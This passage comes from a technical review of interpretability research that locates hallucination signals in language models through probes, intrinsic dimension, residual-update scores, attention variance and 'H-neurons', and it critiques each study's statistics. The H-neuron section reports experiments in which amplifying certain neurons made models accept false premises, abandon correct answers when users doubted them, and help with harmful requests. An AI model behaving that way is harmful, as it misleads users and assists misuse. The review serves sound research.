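Much of the remaining gap seems to come from noise. Suppose one entry of the hidden state contains the signal plus some noise, and another contains only the same noise. The second entry has the same average for both classes, so it contributes nothing to δ. Yet subtracting it from the first leaves the signal clean. A method called linear discriminant analysis uses such relations between entries, by taking as its direction

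w = Σ⁻¹ δ

where Σ here is the matrix that records how the entries vary together within each class. A version that estimates this matrix cautiously scored 0.920, which closes about 73% of the gap. Together with the near-equality of linear and neural-network probes, this supports Lee and colleagues' practical advice to use a well-regularised linear probe on supplied answers. It doesn't show that the model itself represents hallucination as one direction.

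### Where a label is readable and where an error was made

A probe curve shows how easily a label can be read from one token's vector at each depth, but not where the information first exists. The text of a question and its answer already determines whether the answer is correct, so someone with unlimited knowledge could work out the label from the input vectors before any layer has run. Through the layers, the label becomes easier for a simple classifier to read. Because layers add to a shared residual stream, information that one layer writes can also remain readable for many layers, so the best probe may be at a much later layer than the one that supplied the information.

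A probe at the exact answer token also can't show which layer produced an error, because the model chose that token at the previous position. It chooses "Hartford" after all its layers have run on the token before it. Only then does "Hartford" enter the model as input and get hidden states of its own. If the probe at this token works best in layer 16, its hidden states can reflect that the choice was wrong, but that layer ran too late to have produced the choice. In a supplied-answer test, the model under study hasn't made an error at all, so the peak can't show where one arose.

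The choice that leads to a hallucination may come several tokens before the false word. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a model that writes "Tiztoutine is a town in Africa located in the republic of" and finishes with "Niger". The town is in Morocco, which is a kingdom, so no correct country name can follow "the republic of". A probe that flags "Niger" therefore detects a consequence of the earlier wording.

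Probes that read hidden states from the question avoid this timing problem, because the model computes those states before it answers. But they may pick up something that only makes errors likely, such as the signals for unfamiliar subjects that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B.

In a pilot on Qwen2.5-7B, Lee and colleagues added multiples of the mean-shift direction to the hidden state at layer 18 to test whether it affects the answer. Accuracy on TruthfulQA's MC1 measure varied by 5.8 percentage points over the range they tried, and the largest positive and negative multiples gave accuracies outside the results for ten random directions. They report that positive multiples raised accuracy, but by their definition of δ these should push the state towards hallucination, so a sign is presumably reversed somewhere. The pilot suggests that the direction can influence which answer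 the model prefers. Since they changed only layer 18, they couldn't test whether such changes have the most effect at the layer with the best probe.

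## Activation statistics that need no trained classifier

Training a probe takes hundreds or thousands of labelled answers. Researchers have therefore looked for quantities they can calculate directly from a model's hidden states or attention weights, layer by layer, hoping that an unusual value marks the layers involved in hallucination. Most of these statistics point to layers near or somewhat below the middle of the stack. One of them, the variance of attention over certain kinds of word, is the main evidence for the claim that hallucinations originate in layers 2 to 4, but the study behind it never compared correct answers with false ones. The other studies use labels later, to train a detector, find the best layer or check the result.

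### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of independent ways in which the points vary. For example, points on a curled sheet of paper have three coordinates each, but two numbers are enough to locate a point on the sheet. Similarly, a hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, but the states that occur in practice may vary in far fewer independent ways.

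Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, estimate it for each layer from the distances between hidden states. They take one state per question and answer, find its nearest and second-nearest neighbours among the other states in the dataset, and divide the second distance by the first to get a ratio μ. In many dimensions there is so much more room slightly farther out that the second neighbour is usually almost as close as the first. If the states have roughly even density at this small scale, the ratio has the probability density

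f(μ) = d · μ^−(d+1), for μ ≥ 1

where d is the intrinsic dimension. The chance that the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first is then 2^−d, which is one half on a line and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions.

For N ratios, treated as independent, the logarithm of their joint density is N ln d − (d + 1) Σ ln μ. Its slope with respect to d is N/d − Σ ln μ, and setting this slope to zero gives the maximum-likelihood estimate

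d = N / Σ ln μ

Suppose four hidden states have the ratios 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5. Their logarithms are 0.095, 0.182, 0.262 and 0.405, which add up to 0.945, so the estimate is 4/0.945, or about 4.2. Wang and colleagues use a version that fits a straight line to the same kind of ratios.

When they plotted the estimated intrinsic dimension against layer number, they usually found one peak in the intermediate layers and another, often higher, near the output. They suggest that the first peak reflects abstract meaning, which helps in judging whether an answer is true, and that the second appears because the model brings back details of wording as it prepares to predict the next token. Their rule, the First Effective Peak of Intrinsic Dimension (FEPoID), therefore selects the first lasting peak instead of the highest.

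The rule checks the peaks in order, starting from the lowest layer. It discards a peak only if the dimension rises at every step from the next layer to the end of a look-ahead window and finishes above the peak. Suppose the window covers three layers and the dimensions in layers 1 to 10 are 8, 10, 9, 11, 13, 15, 14, 13, 12 and 18. Layer 2 is a peak, but the next three values, 9, 11 and 13, rise steadily and end above it, so the rule discards it. After the peak at layer 6 the values fall, so the rule selects layer 6, even though layer 10 has a higher value. For most models the team used a window of seven layers, so a single drop between layers in the window is enough for the rule to keep a peak.

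Although FEPoID chooses a layer without labels, detecting hallucinations there still requires them. The team trained a small neural-network probe at the chosen layer on 9,000 labelled answers for each question-answering dataset. The next table compares FEPoID with other ways to choose the layer for such a probe. RankMe estimates how many directions the hidden states substantially use, and curvature measures how sharply they turn from one token to the next. Validation loss is the probe's error on held-out examples after one training run. Relative gradient norm measures the size of the corrections to the probe calculated from the examples, and signal-to-noise ratio measures how consistent those corrections are. The scores are AUROCs for chat versions of the models, averaged over five datasets.

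| Criterion | Uses labels to choose | Llama-3.1-8B, end of answer | Mistral-7B, end of answer | Llama-3.1-8B, end of first sentence | Mistral-7B, end of first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | no | 0.686 | 0.739 | 0.821 | 0.752 |
| Lowest curvature | no | 0.697 | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.864 |
| Validation loss | yes | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.875 | 0.866 |
| Relative gradient norm | yes | 0.688 | 0.771 | 0.769 | 0.818 |
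| Signal-to-noise ratio | yes | 0.603 | 0.744 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | no | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.850 | 0.840 |
| FEPoID | no | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.875 | 0.869 |

The probe scores 0.03 to 0.05 lower when it uses the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension instead of the layer FEPoID selects. On three of the five datasets, the highest value often occurs in very late layers, where the probe does worse. The two gradient measures and RankMe fail more clearly.

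Choosing a layer by validation loss, however, works about as well as FEPoID on questions, and slightly better on the smallest model tested, Llama-3.2-1B (0.711 against 0.706). Wang and colleagues call it impractical to evaluate every layer, but by their own timings, training and checking a probe on all 32 layers of Llama takes about 30 seconds, compared with 10 for computing the intrinsic dimensions. Anyone who then trains a probe on the chosen layer needs the same labels anyway. On summaries, FEPoID did better for Mistral, scoring 0.771 compared with 0.741 for curvature and 0.712 for validation loss. For Llama, every criterion scored between 0.55 and 0.61 on summaries, so no choice of layer helped much.

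Intrinsic dimension describes all the answers in a dataset together, right and wrong, so it can't show which ones are hallucinations. The team used a local version, which gives each answer its own dimension, as a baseline, but it scored only 0.530 for Llama and 0.558 for Mistral.

The explanation for the two peaks is also only partly tested. The team trained linear probes at the selected layer of Llama-3.1-8B and up to three layers on either side, both for factual correctness and for tasks such as sorting news articles by topic. They report that the selected layer was the best or close to it. This supports the idea that the first peak is a good place to read meaning, but showing that the model represents mostly wording at the later peak would require comparing the two.

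### The end of the first sentence

The right half of the table shows the results of a simpler change, which the team calls first-sentence truncation: they read the hidden state at the end of the first sentence instead of the end of the answer. A short program finds the first full stop that isn't part of a decimal number, an abbreviation, an initial or an ellipsis. With FEPoID, this change raises Llama's average from 0.725 to 0.875 and Mistral's from 0.853 to 0.869.

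Llama gains more because it tends to write until it reaches the 30-token limit, whereas Mistral usually stops after one sentence. When asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, Llama answered no, then wrote that both were American and changed its answer to yes. In other cases it repeated itself or moved to another subject. The last token's hidden state then reflects this extra text as well as the answer.

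For Llama, the choice of token therefore matters more than the choice between most of these criteria, much as Orgad and colleagues found when they probed the exact answer. Truncation approximates the position of that answer without a second language model to locate it. It also helps methods that use no hidden states. For Llama, it raised the score of predictive entropy, which depends only on the model's output probabilities, from 0.582 to 0.764.

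The intrinsic dimension at the selected layers barely changed, even though hallucination detection improved greatly. The height of the peak therefore can't measure how much a layer reveals about errors.

### How each layer updates the hidden state

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, look at what each layer adds to the residual stream instead of at the hidden state itself. Their ICR score (Information Contribution to Residual Stream) is meant to show whether attention or the feed-forward sublayer dominates the update. For token i, they calculate the update

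Δh_i = h_i(ℓ) − h_i(ℓ−1)

and then measure how far it points towards the hidden state of every token j in the context:

p_ij = Δh_i · h_j / |h_j|

A softmax turns these values into a distribution over tokens. The ICR score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between this distribution and the layer's average attention weights. The team uses only the 20 tokens that receive the most attention. DoLa uses the same measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence, to choose a layer.

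Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that attention drives the update, because the hidden state moves towards the tokens it attends to. They interpret a high score as a sign that the feed-forward sublayer contributes more. But an attention head multiplies hidden states by learned matrices, which can turn them in any direction, so the score could be high even in a layer where attention supplied the whole update.

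The average score follows a similar curve on four datasets. In Qwen2.5-7B it is low in layers 0 to 3, highest around layers 10 to 15, and lower again after layer 21. This curve describes how the model processes text in general, so the team used labels to test whether the score is related to hallucination. On HaluEval, the score separated correct from hallucinated answers with an AUROC above 0.7 in ten layers of Qwen2.5-7B, with the highest, 0.769, in layer 11. The best layer in Llama-3-8B was layer 10 of 32, with 0.745, and in Gemma-2-9B it was layer 21 of 42, with 0.731.

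These figures need no trained classifier, but the team then trained one, the ICR Probe, on the scores from all layers. It reached 0.800 for Qwen on HaluEval, only 0.031 above the best single layer's raw score. The next table shows how the result for Gemma changes when the classifier doesn't receive the scores from one section of the layers.

| Scores used | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
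|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0.844 | 0.814 | 0.841 | 0.800 |
| Without layers 0 to 13 | 0.783 | 0.805 | 0.813 | 0.789 |
| Without layers 15 to 28 | 0.777 | 0.758 | 0.742 | 0.720 |
| Without layers 29 to 41 | 0.729 | 0.792 | 0.794 | 0.766 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the middle layers are critical. Their results support this on three datasets, but on HaluEval the deep layers matter most. The experiment removes layers only from the detector's input and leaves the model unchanged, so it can't show which layers produce the errors.

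In another test, they replaced the attention weights with a uniform distribution, so the score measured only how evenly the update points towards different tokens. The classifier still scored 0.799 on HaluEval and at least 0.772 on the other datasets. Most of its success therefore doesn't depend on the comparison with attention, which casts doubt on the idea that the score works by separating attention from feed-forward contributions.

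The signal also transfers between datasets less reliably than the stable curve might suggest. Trained on SQuAD, the ICR Probe for Llama scored 0.763 on SQuAD but 0.566 on TriviaQA.

### Usable information in the question

In *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024) study questions that a supplied passage may not answer. One passage is about a fish called Asta and his friends, who find a note in a bottle. It answers "What was the name of the fish?" but not "Were they excited?" A model that answers the second question is making a claim that the passage doesn't support.

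Their statistic measures how much the passage helps the model predict the words of the question. At each layer ℓ, they use the logit lens to read the probability of each question token given the tokens before it. For a question q with T tokens and a passage c,

H_ℓ(q | c) = −(1/T) Σ log₂ p_ℓ(q_t | earlier tokens, c)

I_ℓ = H_ℓ(q | no passage) − H_ℓ(q | c)

If the passage raises a token's probability from 1/8 to 1/2, the token's surprise falls from 3 bits to 1, so the token contributes 2 bits before averaging. Layer-wise usable information is the sum of I_ℓ over all layers. It can be negative because at some layers the passage makes the question harder to predict.

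The calculation uses no labels or trained classifier. Kim and colleagues used labels only to evaluate it, on datasets that mark each question as answerable or unanswerable from its passage. They report that low values identify unanswerable questions better than several baselines do, including semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of many sampled answers. The method takes little extra compute because the second run processes only the short question.

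The score depends heavily on the instruction that accompanies the question. With no instruction, it averages about −4 to −5 on the conversational dataset QuAC, while the instruction "Is this answerable?" brings it slightly above zero. The team takes this as evidence that the score reflects ambiguity in the prompt. For 100 QuAC questions, they also tested other instructions:

| Instruction | Answerable | Unanswerable | Difference |
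|---|---|---|---|
| Is this question answerable? | 0.322 | 0.321 | 0.001 |
| Can you give the correct answer? | 0.180 | 0.117 | 0.064 |
| Did your family like cappuccino? | 0.180 | 0.155 | 0.025 |
| Do you like your answer? | 0.161 | −0.023 | 0.184 |

The instruction about answerability hardly separates answerable from unanswerable questions on average, while the irrelevant question about cappuccino separates them a little. Changing the instruction can shift the score by more than most of the differences between the two groups. A fixed threshold would therefore work only for prompts with the same wording.

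One result does connect the score with correctness. With the instruction "Are you certain about the answer?", the score averaged 0.467 for correct answers to answerable questions and 0.509 when the model rightly declined to answer. Wrong answers averaged 0.019 on answerable questions and −0.058 on unanswerable ones. These averages again come from 100 examples and have no margins of error.

Kim and colleagues found that layer 6 separated answerable from unanswerable questions well, but that single layers were unstable, and they concluded that the sum over all layers is necessary. They don't identify any one layer as the source of the problem. Part of the instability may come from the logit lens, which is unreliable in early layers.

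Their comparison with single-layer detectors is also hard to interpret. On the question set SQuAD, summing over all layers classified 74.8% of cases correctly without an instruction, compared with 26.1% for an earlier method applied to the first layer. If there are only two possible labels, as is normal for answerability, reversing every first-layer prediction would raise that method's accuracy to 73.9%. On Natural Questions, the reversed predictions would be 83.0% accurate, compared with 55.9% for all layers. The low first-layer figures may therefore reflect a reversed label or another error in the comparison, and they don't show that the first layer lacks the information.

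### Attention variance and layers 2 to 4

Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2025) claim in *SYMLoc* that hallucinations start close to the first layer. They studied five kinds of words that they expected to trigger hallucinations, which were modifiers, names, numbers, negations such as "not", and words that mark exceptions, such as "except". They used a standard language-processing tool and keyword lists to find these words in questions from HaluEval and TruthfulQA, and ran the questions through three Gemma-2 models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

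For each input and layer, they averaged the attention that the words of one kind receive. With A_h[i, j] for the attention that token i pays to token j in head h, S for the set of words, H for the number of heads and T for the number of tokens, the average is

a = (1 / (H · T · |S|)) Σ A_h[i, j]

where the sum runs over all heads, all tokens i and the words j in S. They then took the standard deviation of a across inputs. It peaked in layers 2 to 4 in the Gemma and Llama models, most sharply for negations and exceptions. Lamba and colleagues interpret the spread as instability that passes up through the residual stream and leads to false answers.

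A fault in the early layers is plausible in principle, but in Geva and colleagues' account of recall, feed-forward sublayers do most of the processing in those layers, and attention variance doesn't measure that processing.

The standard deviation also covers all inputs together, whether the model answered them correctly or falsely. The study shows that attention varies more in some layers and for some kinds of word, but not that it varies more when the model hallucinates. Comparing correct and false answers would have been difficult with these data because there were so few correct ones. The models hallucinated on roughly 70 to 90% of the HaluEval questions in each category and on 86 to 100% of the TruthfulQA questions.

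Comparing kinds of words doesn't consistently support the theory either. If the early variance caused hallucinations, questions with negations should have especially high error rates. On HaluEval, these questions have the lowest error rate of the five categories in four of the five models. For Llama-2-7B, their rate is 70.3%, compared with 76.8% for numbers. On TruthfulQA, they have the highest rate in three models and the lowest in the other two.

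Some of the variance must come from the length of the inputs. Each token's attention weights add up to 1, so if S included every token, a would equal 1/T, which is 0.10 for an input of 10 tokens and 0.025 for one of 40. a will therefore vary across questions of different lengths even if the model attends to every word equally. The variance also tends to shrink where the average is lower, and attention to these words falls in higher layers. For negations in Llama-3.1-8B, the median drops from 0.018 at layer 15 to 0.003 at layer 28. The study doesn't correct for either effect.

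The standard deviation reported at the early peak is also puzzling. It is 0.16 to 0.17 for the two Llama models, but in the paper's example questions for these models, the relevant words receive at most 0.014 of the attention at layer 3. A quantity between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.014 can't have a standard deviation above √(0.014 × 0.986), or about 0.12. The examples may be untypical, but the average would have to be much higher for the figures to agree.

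Lamba and colleagues also found a second surge, which they place at layer 32 in all models. This can't be right, because their own figure gives Gemma-2-2B only 26 layers. Layer 32 is the last layer in the two Llama models, but it is only about three quarters of the way up Gemma-2-9B, which has 42. They attribute the second surge to producing the output and not to a cause of hallucination. That may be correct, but they offer no test that would rule out the late surge as a cause without also ruling out the early one.

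An intervention could provide such a test, for example by steadying attention in layers 2 to 4 and checking whether the answers improve, but SYMLoc does not include one. In the closest experiment, Li, Chi and colleagues switched off attention in layer 3 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, and accuracy rose by no more than would be expected by chance.

### When the statistic is split by correctness

In *What are Models Thinking about?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) computed several statistics separately for factual and hallucinated outputs. One of these, the sharpness of feed-forward activations, falls after layer 20 in nearly the same way for both. Without the factual outputs for comparison, a researcher might mistake this drop for a sign of hallucination.

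Attention, however, was more dispersed in hallucinated outputs in their data. The difference was clear on HaluEval and less clear on summaries of news articles. The share of attention that goes to earlier tokens distinguished hallucinated outputs from the others on the summaries but not on HaluEval. So a statistic can vary strongly with depth yet be unrelated to errors, or be related to them on only one task.

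Lee and Yoshinaga, in *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, made a similar comparison for models that judge statements true or false, using the logit lens to follow words such as "True" and "False" through the layers. In wrong verdicts, the gap between the two was narrower and the rejected word's rank varied more. But "True" also tended to rise earlier than "False" whether or not the statement was true, a difference between layers caused by the task rather than by an error. They trained a classifier on labelled statements to detect wrong verdicts.

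Even a difference between correct and false answers may come from the input, because the questions a model gets wrong are often longer, rarer or missing a needed passage. Comparing right and wrong answers sampled for the same question would hold the input constant. Usable information would then be the same for every answer, because Kim and colleagues calculate it before the model answers. The attention among the question's words would also be the same. The ICR score could differ, because it uses the answer's tokens.

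## Whether the cause is a few neurons or is spread over all layers

A layer may be the wrong unit for locating hallucinations, since the cause could be a handful of neurons that make a model answer when it lacks the facts, or it could be spread over all layers. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that both small groups of neurons and an average over all layers can predict hallucinations, but there is much less evidence that either causes them.

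### Finding H-neurons

A feed-forward sublayer expands each token's vector x into a longer vector z, then projects the result back into the residual stream. Each entry of z is a neuron. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total. In most current models the calculation is

z = φ(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_up · x)

m = W_down · z = Σ z_j w_j

where φ is a nonlinear function, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and w_j is column j of W_down. Neuron j can only write along the direction w_j, and its activation z_j sets how much it writes.

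Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that contribute more when an answer is false. The team, from Tsinghua University, measured a neuron's contribution with a quantity called CETT:

CETT_j = |z_j| · |w_j| / |m|

CETT is described as the fraction of the information flow that comes from neuron j, but it isn't a true share, because contributions can cancel. If one neuron adds 3 in some direction and another adds −2, the total is 1, so their scores are 3 and 2. CETT also ignores the sign of z_j, so a neuron gets the same score whether it adds a given amount along w_j or in the opposite direction.

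For each of six models, the team sampled ten answers to every TriviaQA question. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without declining. GPT-4o marked the tokens that stated the answer, and the team averaged each neuron's CETT score over those tokens. The team then trained a logistic regression to recognise false answers from these averages. The negative examples were correct answers and the remaining tokens of all responses, which discourages the classifier from choosing neurons that respond to any answer. Instead of the usual squared penalty, the training loss has an L1 penalty, λ Σ |θ_j|, where θ_j is the weight of neuron j. This sets most weights to exactly zero, and the neurons left with positive weights are the H-neurons. The team chose λ based on the classifier's accuracy and how well the model still answered TriviaQA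 questions with these neurons switched off.

The next table compares this classifier with one trained on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Each test set contains equal numbers of correct and hallucinated responses, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The last two columns cover questions about things that don't exist, such as who makes a made-up medicine.

| Model | H-neurons per million | TriviaQA, random neurons | TriviaQA, H-neurons | Invented things, random neurons | Invented things, H-neurons |
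|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 350 | 61.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% | 91.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 10 | 61.1% | 81.0% | 57.4% | 86.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100 | 62.0% | 76.9% | 56.9% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 180 | 65.2% | 83.6% | 58.2% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 56.1% | 70.1% | 50.6% | 43.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10 | 68.4% | 82.7% | 69.6% | 96.7% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, 20 per million is only about nine neurons, yet their accuracy in detecting hallucinations on TriviaQA is 14 points higher than that of nine random neurons. The classifiers also work on biomedical questions, with accuracies of 66.0 to 75.5%. Gao and colleagues write that H-neurons beat random neurons in every setting, but for Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, they do worse than both random neurons and guessing. The other models' high scores on these questions may be easier to get than they look, because the correct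 response is presumably to decline, and a refusal reads quite differently from an answer. Random neurons already reach 80.9% on these questions for Mistral-7B.

The paper doesn't report which layers the H-neurons lie in, so it doesn't show whether early, middle or late layers matter most. The scores, as the paper defines CETT, also come from positions where the answer is already part of the input. The model has chosen at least the first token of the answer by then, as it has with probes at the exact answer token.

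### What scaling the neurons changes

To find out what H-neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by a factor α between 0 and 3 as the model answered. They measured four behaviours: accepting a false premise (for example, that cats have feathers), following a passage that contradicts known facts, giving up a correct answer when the user doubts it, and helping with harmful requests. All four generally became more common as α increased. The team concludes that H-neurons carry a general tendency to comply with the user, and that hallucination is one result.

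The effect is modest, with a reported average slope of about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of α, switching the neurons off would reduce compliance by about 3 points. In some cases, compliance also rises and falls as α grows. Gemma-3-4B, for example, gave in to the user's doubts more often at first, then less often.

The paper reports no control run that scaled random neurons instead. Tripling the activations of any group of neurons might weaken a model's resistance to bad requests, so the experiment doesn't show that H-neurons are special in this respect. The passage test also measures nearly the opposite of one kind of hallucination, because a model that repeats a false passage makes a non-factual claim but is faithful to the supplied text. None of the four tests measures how often the model gets ordinary factual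 questions wrong.

Gao and colleagues also traced H-neurons back to pre-training. Classifiers trained on the chat models also detected false answers by the base models, with AUROCs above 0.86 for the two Mistral models on TriviaQA. The weights of H-neurons changed less than those of most other neurons during later training. On a scale where 0.5 is average and 1 is the most stable, they averaged about 0.97 in Mistral-Small. For the Gemma and Llama models, the paper gives only a lower limit of 0.58, so H-neurons in those models may be little more stable than average. The classifiers' transfer to base models is stronger evidence than the weight stability that the signal predates chat training.

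### Transfer to other tasks

If H-neurons reflect a general tendency, a classifier built on them should work for many kinds of questions. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested this on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, training an L1 classifier for each of six domains and applying it to all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains, so the classifiers lost more than three quarters of their advantage over guessing when applied to other domains. In every model, the AUROC was at least 0.16 lower across domains than within them.

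However, only one of the domains, TriviaQA, requires the model to state facts in its own words. The others are multiple-choice questions about law and science, the sentiment of financial news, moral judgments, and whether a piece of code has a security flaw. Labeling a neutral sentence positive is an error, but it's not usually called a hallucination. The experiment therefore shows that neurons that predict errors in one kind of task don't predict them in another. It provides little evidence about whether neurons that predict errors on factual questions about one subject would also predict them on another subject.

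The classifiers transfer best between law and science, at 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both domains involve structured logical reasoning. But they are the only two multiple-choice domains, so the classifiers may have learned something about that format.

Some classifiers score far below chance on a domain they weren't trained on. In Nemotron-Mini-4B, the classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgments, which Vaddi and Vaddi take as evidence that the same neurons predict errors in one domain and correct answers in the other. A simpler possibility is that the model favors a different answer in each task. Both tasks have two possible answers, and if the model says "yes" too often in one, most of its errors there are "yes" answers, so a classifier can predict errors just by detecting "yes". If the model says "no" too often in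 the other task, the same classifier will be wrong most of the time.

The individual figures are also uncertain, because the test sets contain only 26 to 264 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B on financial sentiment, the AUROC is 0.890 in the paper's main results but 0.662 in its robustness check, with a 95% interval of 0.529 to 0.777. The average gap is too large for this kind of noise to explain.

Vaddi and Vaddi also tried to change the models' answers by multiplying H-neuron activations by factors from 0 to 3 in three models, with 200 questions per domain. Switching the neurons off changed the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316), which is about seven answers out of 3,600. Tripling the activations also had almost no effect. They conclude that H-neurons are markers of hallucination and that changing so few neurons isn't enough to control it. But unlike the original CETT, their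 version keeps the sign of the activation and doesn't divide by the sublayer's total output, so they may have selected different neurons.

### Arbitrary choices among similar neurons

An L1 penalty can select a neuron that is no more important than many it leaves out. Suppose two neurons always have the same score, and the classifier needs a total weight of 6 on that score. It can put 6 on one neuron and 0 on the other, or 3 on each. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights, which is 6 either way. A squared penalty is proportional to 36 in the first case and 18 in the second, so it favours splitting the weight equally.

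If the first neuron's score is always 1% larger than the second's, a weight of 5.94 on the first gives the same predictions as a weight of 6 on the second. The L1 penalty is lower for the smaller weight, so training puts all the weight on the first neuron and none on the second. In a real model, neurons with similar behaviour differ by small amounts of noise, so which one gets the weight can depend on which questions are in the training data.

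Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, checked how much this affects H-neurons. They repeated the selection with Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, on TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and Natural Questions (web questions). Each classifier used only two to nine neurons, and detection worked in all six combinations of model and dataset. For Gemma, the AUROC was 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on Natural Questions. Cavus and colleagues say that Gemma's results on TriviaQA and BioASQ exceed the original ones, but they compare AUROC minus 0.5 with Gao and colleagues' gain in accuracy over random neurons, which is a different measure.

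Unlike Gao and colleagues, who had excluded refusals, they counted a refusal as a wrong answer. They labeled a question as hallucinated if none of ten responses matched the reference, so their classifiers may partly detect refusals.

The next table shows three checks on the neurons selected for Gemma. The second column counts those whose scores have a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one neuron outside the selected set. The third shows how similar the selected sets are when the training data are resampled, measured as the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either set. The last counts the selected neurons that also rank at the top under a squared penalty.

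| Dataset | With a close match outside the set | Similarity between resamples | Also at the top with a squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7 of 10 | 0.47 | 1 of 10 |
| BioASQ | 8 of 8 | 0.69 | 2 of 8 |
| Natural Questions | 4 of 4 | 0.45 | 0 of 4 |

A similarity of 0.47 means that two sets of ten neurons share six or seven. Vaddi and Vaddi found almost the same value, 0.467, when they retrained their classifiers with different random seeds. So the choice isn't random, but a fair part of it changes between runs. Cavus and colleagues don't report how many unselected neurons have equally close matches. With 348,160 neurons to compare, such matches may be common, which would strengthen their conclusion that the selected neurons are not unique.

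A few neurons recurred across datasets or models. The most consistent is in layer 16 of 34 (relative depth about 0.47), and two others are in layers 26 (about 0.76) and 29 (about 0.85). These are among the few reported positions for H-neurons, and they aren't all in one layer. No neuron appeared in the sets for all three datasets, and BioASQ and Natural Questions shared none. Yet each classifier scored above chance on the other two datasets, from 0.626 to 0.868. One would expect this if many neurons carry overlapping information and the penalty keeps different ones each time.

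### Why the replications disagree about causation

Vaddi and Vaddi found no causal effect, while Cavus and colleagues report a significant one. The second team switched neurons off or doubled their activations, and measured the percentage of correct answers:

| Model and dataset | Unmodified | H-neurons off | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
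| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

Switching these neurons off made both models less accurate. If the neurons caused hallucinations, accuracy should have risen. Cavus and colleagues still count the result as support for causal control because the change is statistically significant (p < 0.001 and p = 0.026).

Those tests compare the altered model with the unmodified one, not with the random control. In Gemma, altering random neurons accounts for 1.4 of the 2.4 points, which leaves a difference of five questions in 500. In MedGemma, altering random neurons changed accuracy twice as much as altering H-neurons did, and in the opposite direction. The p-value for Gemma may also be too small. The team repeated the test with five random seeds, and the scores varied by only 0.3 to 0.4 points. Scores on different samples of 500 questions would typically vary by about 2.2 points,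 so the seeds almost certainly used the same questions. If the test pooled all five runs, it treated repeated answers to the same question as independent evidence.

Both teams' measures are poorly suited to detecting the effect that Gao and colleagues proposed. If H-neurons make a model answer when it should decline, switching them off would replace false answers with refusals. Cavus and colleagues score both as wrong, so the model's accuracy would stay the same, or fall if it also began to decline questions it could answer. Most of Vaddi and Vaddi's tasks have the model choose from a short list of options, which leaves it little room to decline. A test of the original claim would count correct answers, false answers and refusals separately, and would switch off random neurons as a control.

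The overlap between neurons is another reason to expect small effects. Switching off one neuron in a correlated group leaves the others active, and other layers may compensate for the loss. A null result for nine neurons therefore doesn't show that the whole group has no influence.

### Neurons for fake citations

Invented references let researchers compare several kinds of error within a single answer. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B write references from memory and checked the title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a publication's identification code) against databases. They then looked for neurons that predict an error in each field.

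Their method makes the selection of neurons less arbitrary. It adds a small squared penalty to the L1 penalty, so similar neurons tend to share the weight. The team repeated the regression on 20 random halves of the training data and kept only the neurons selected in more than 60% of the runs. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron passed this test. The next table shows where the neurons lie and how the accuracy of the targeted field changes when the team alters them.

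| Field | Neurons | In the lower / middle / upper third of the layers | Unmodified | Neurons off | Random neurons off | Neurons × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 25 / 34 / 42% | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Authors | 78 | 13 / 60 / 27% | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Year | 129 | 16 / 37 / 47% | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% | 27.7% |
| Venue | 51 | 49 / 20 / 31% | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
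| DOI | 30 | 67 / 23 / 10% | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

The neurons are concentrated in different layers for different parts of a citation. Most of the DOI neurons are in the lower third of the layers and most of the author neurons are in the middle third, while title and year neurons tend to be nearer the top. Chen and colleagues also trained probes on the hidden states of the same model, and the probes often work best in layers away from where the neurons are concentrated. The best layer for detecting a wrong DOI is layer 48 of 64, although two thirds of the DOI neurons are in the lowest 22 layers. The best layer for detecting a wrong year is layer 2, although nearly half of the year neurons are in the top third.

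Suppressing the neurons clearly improved accuracy only for titles and authors, compared with the unmodified model, although Chen and colleagues conclude that it improves accuracy across the fields of a reference. Years and venues got worse, and the average gain over the five fields was about 1 point. Each condition covers only about 100 references, so even the gains of 6 points are uncertain.

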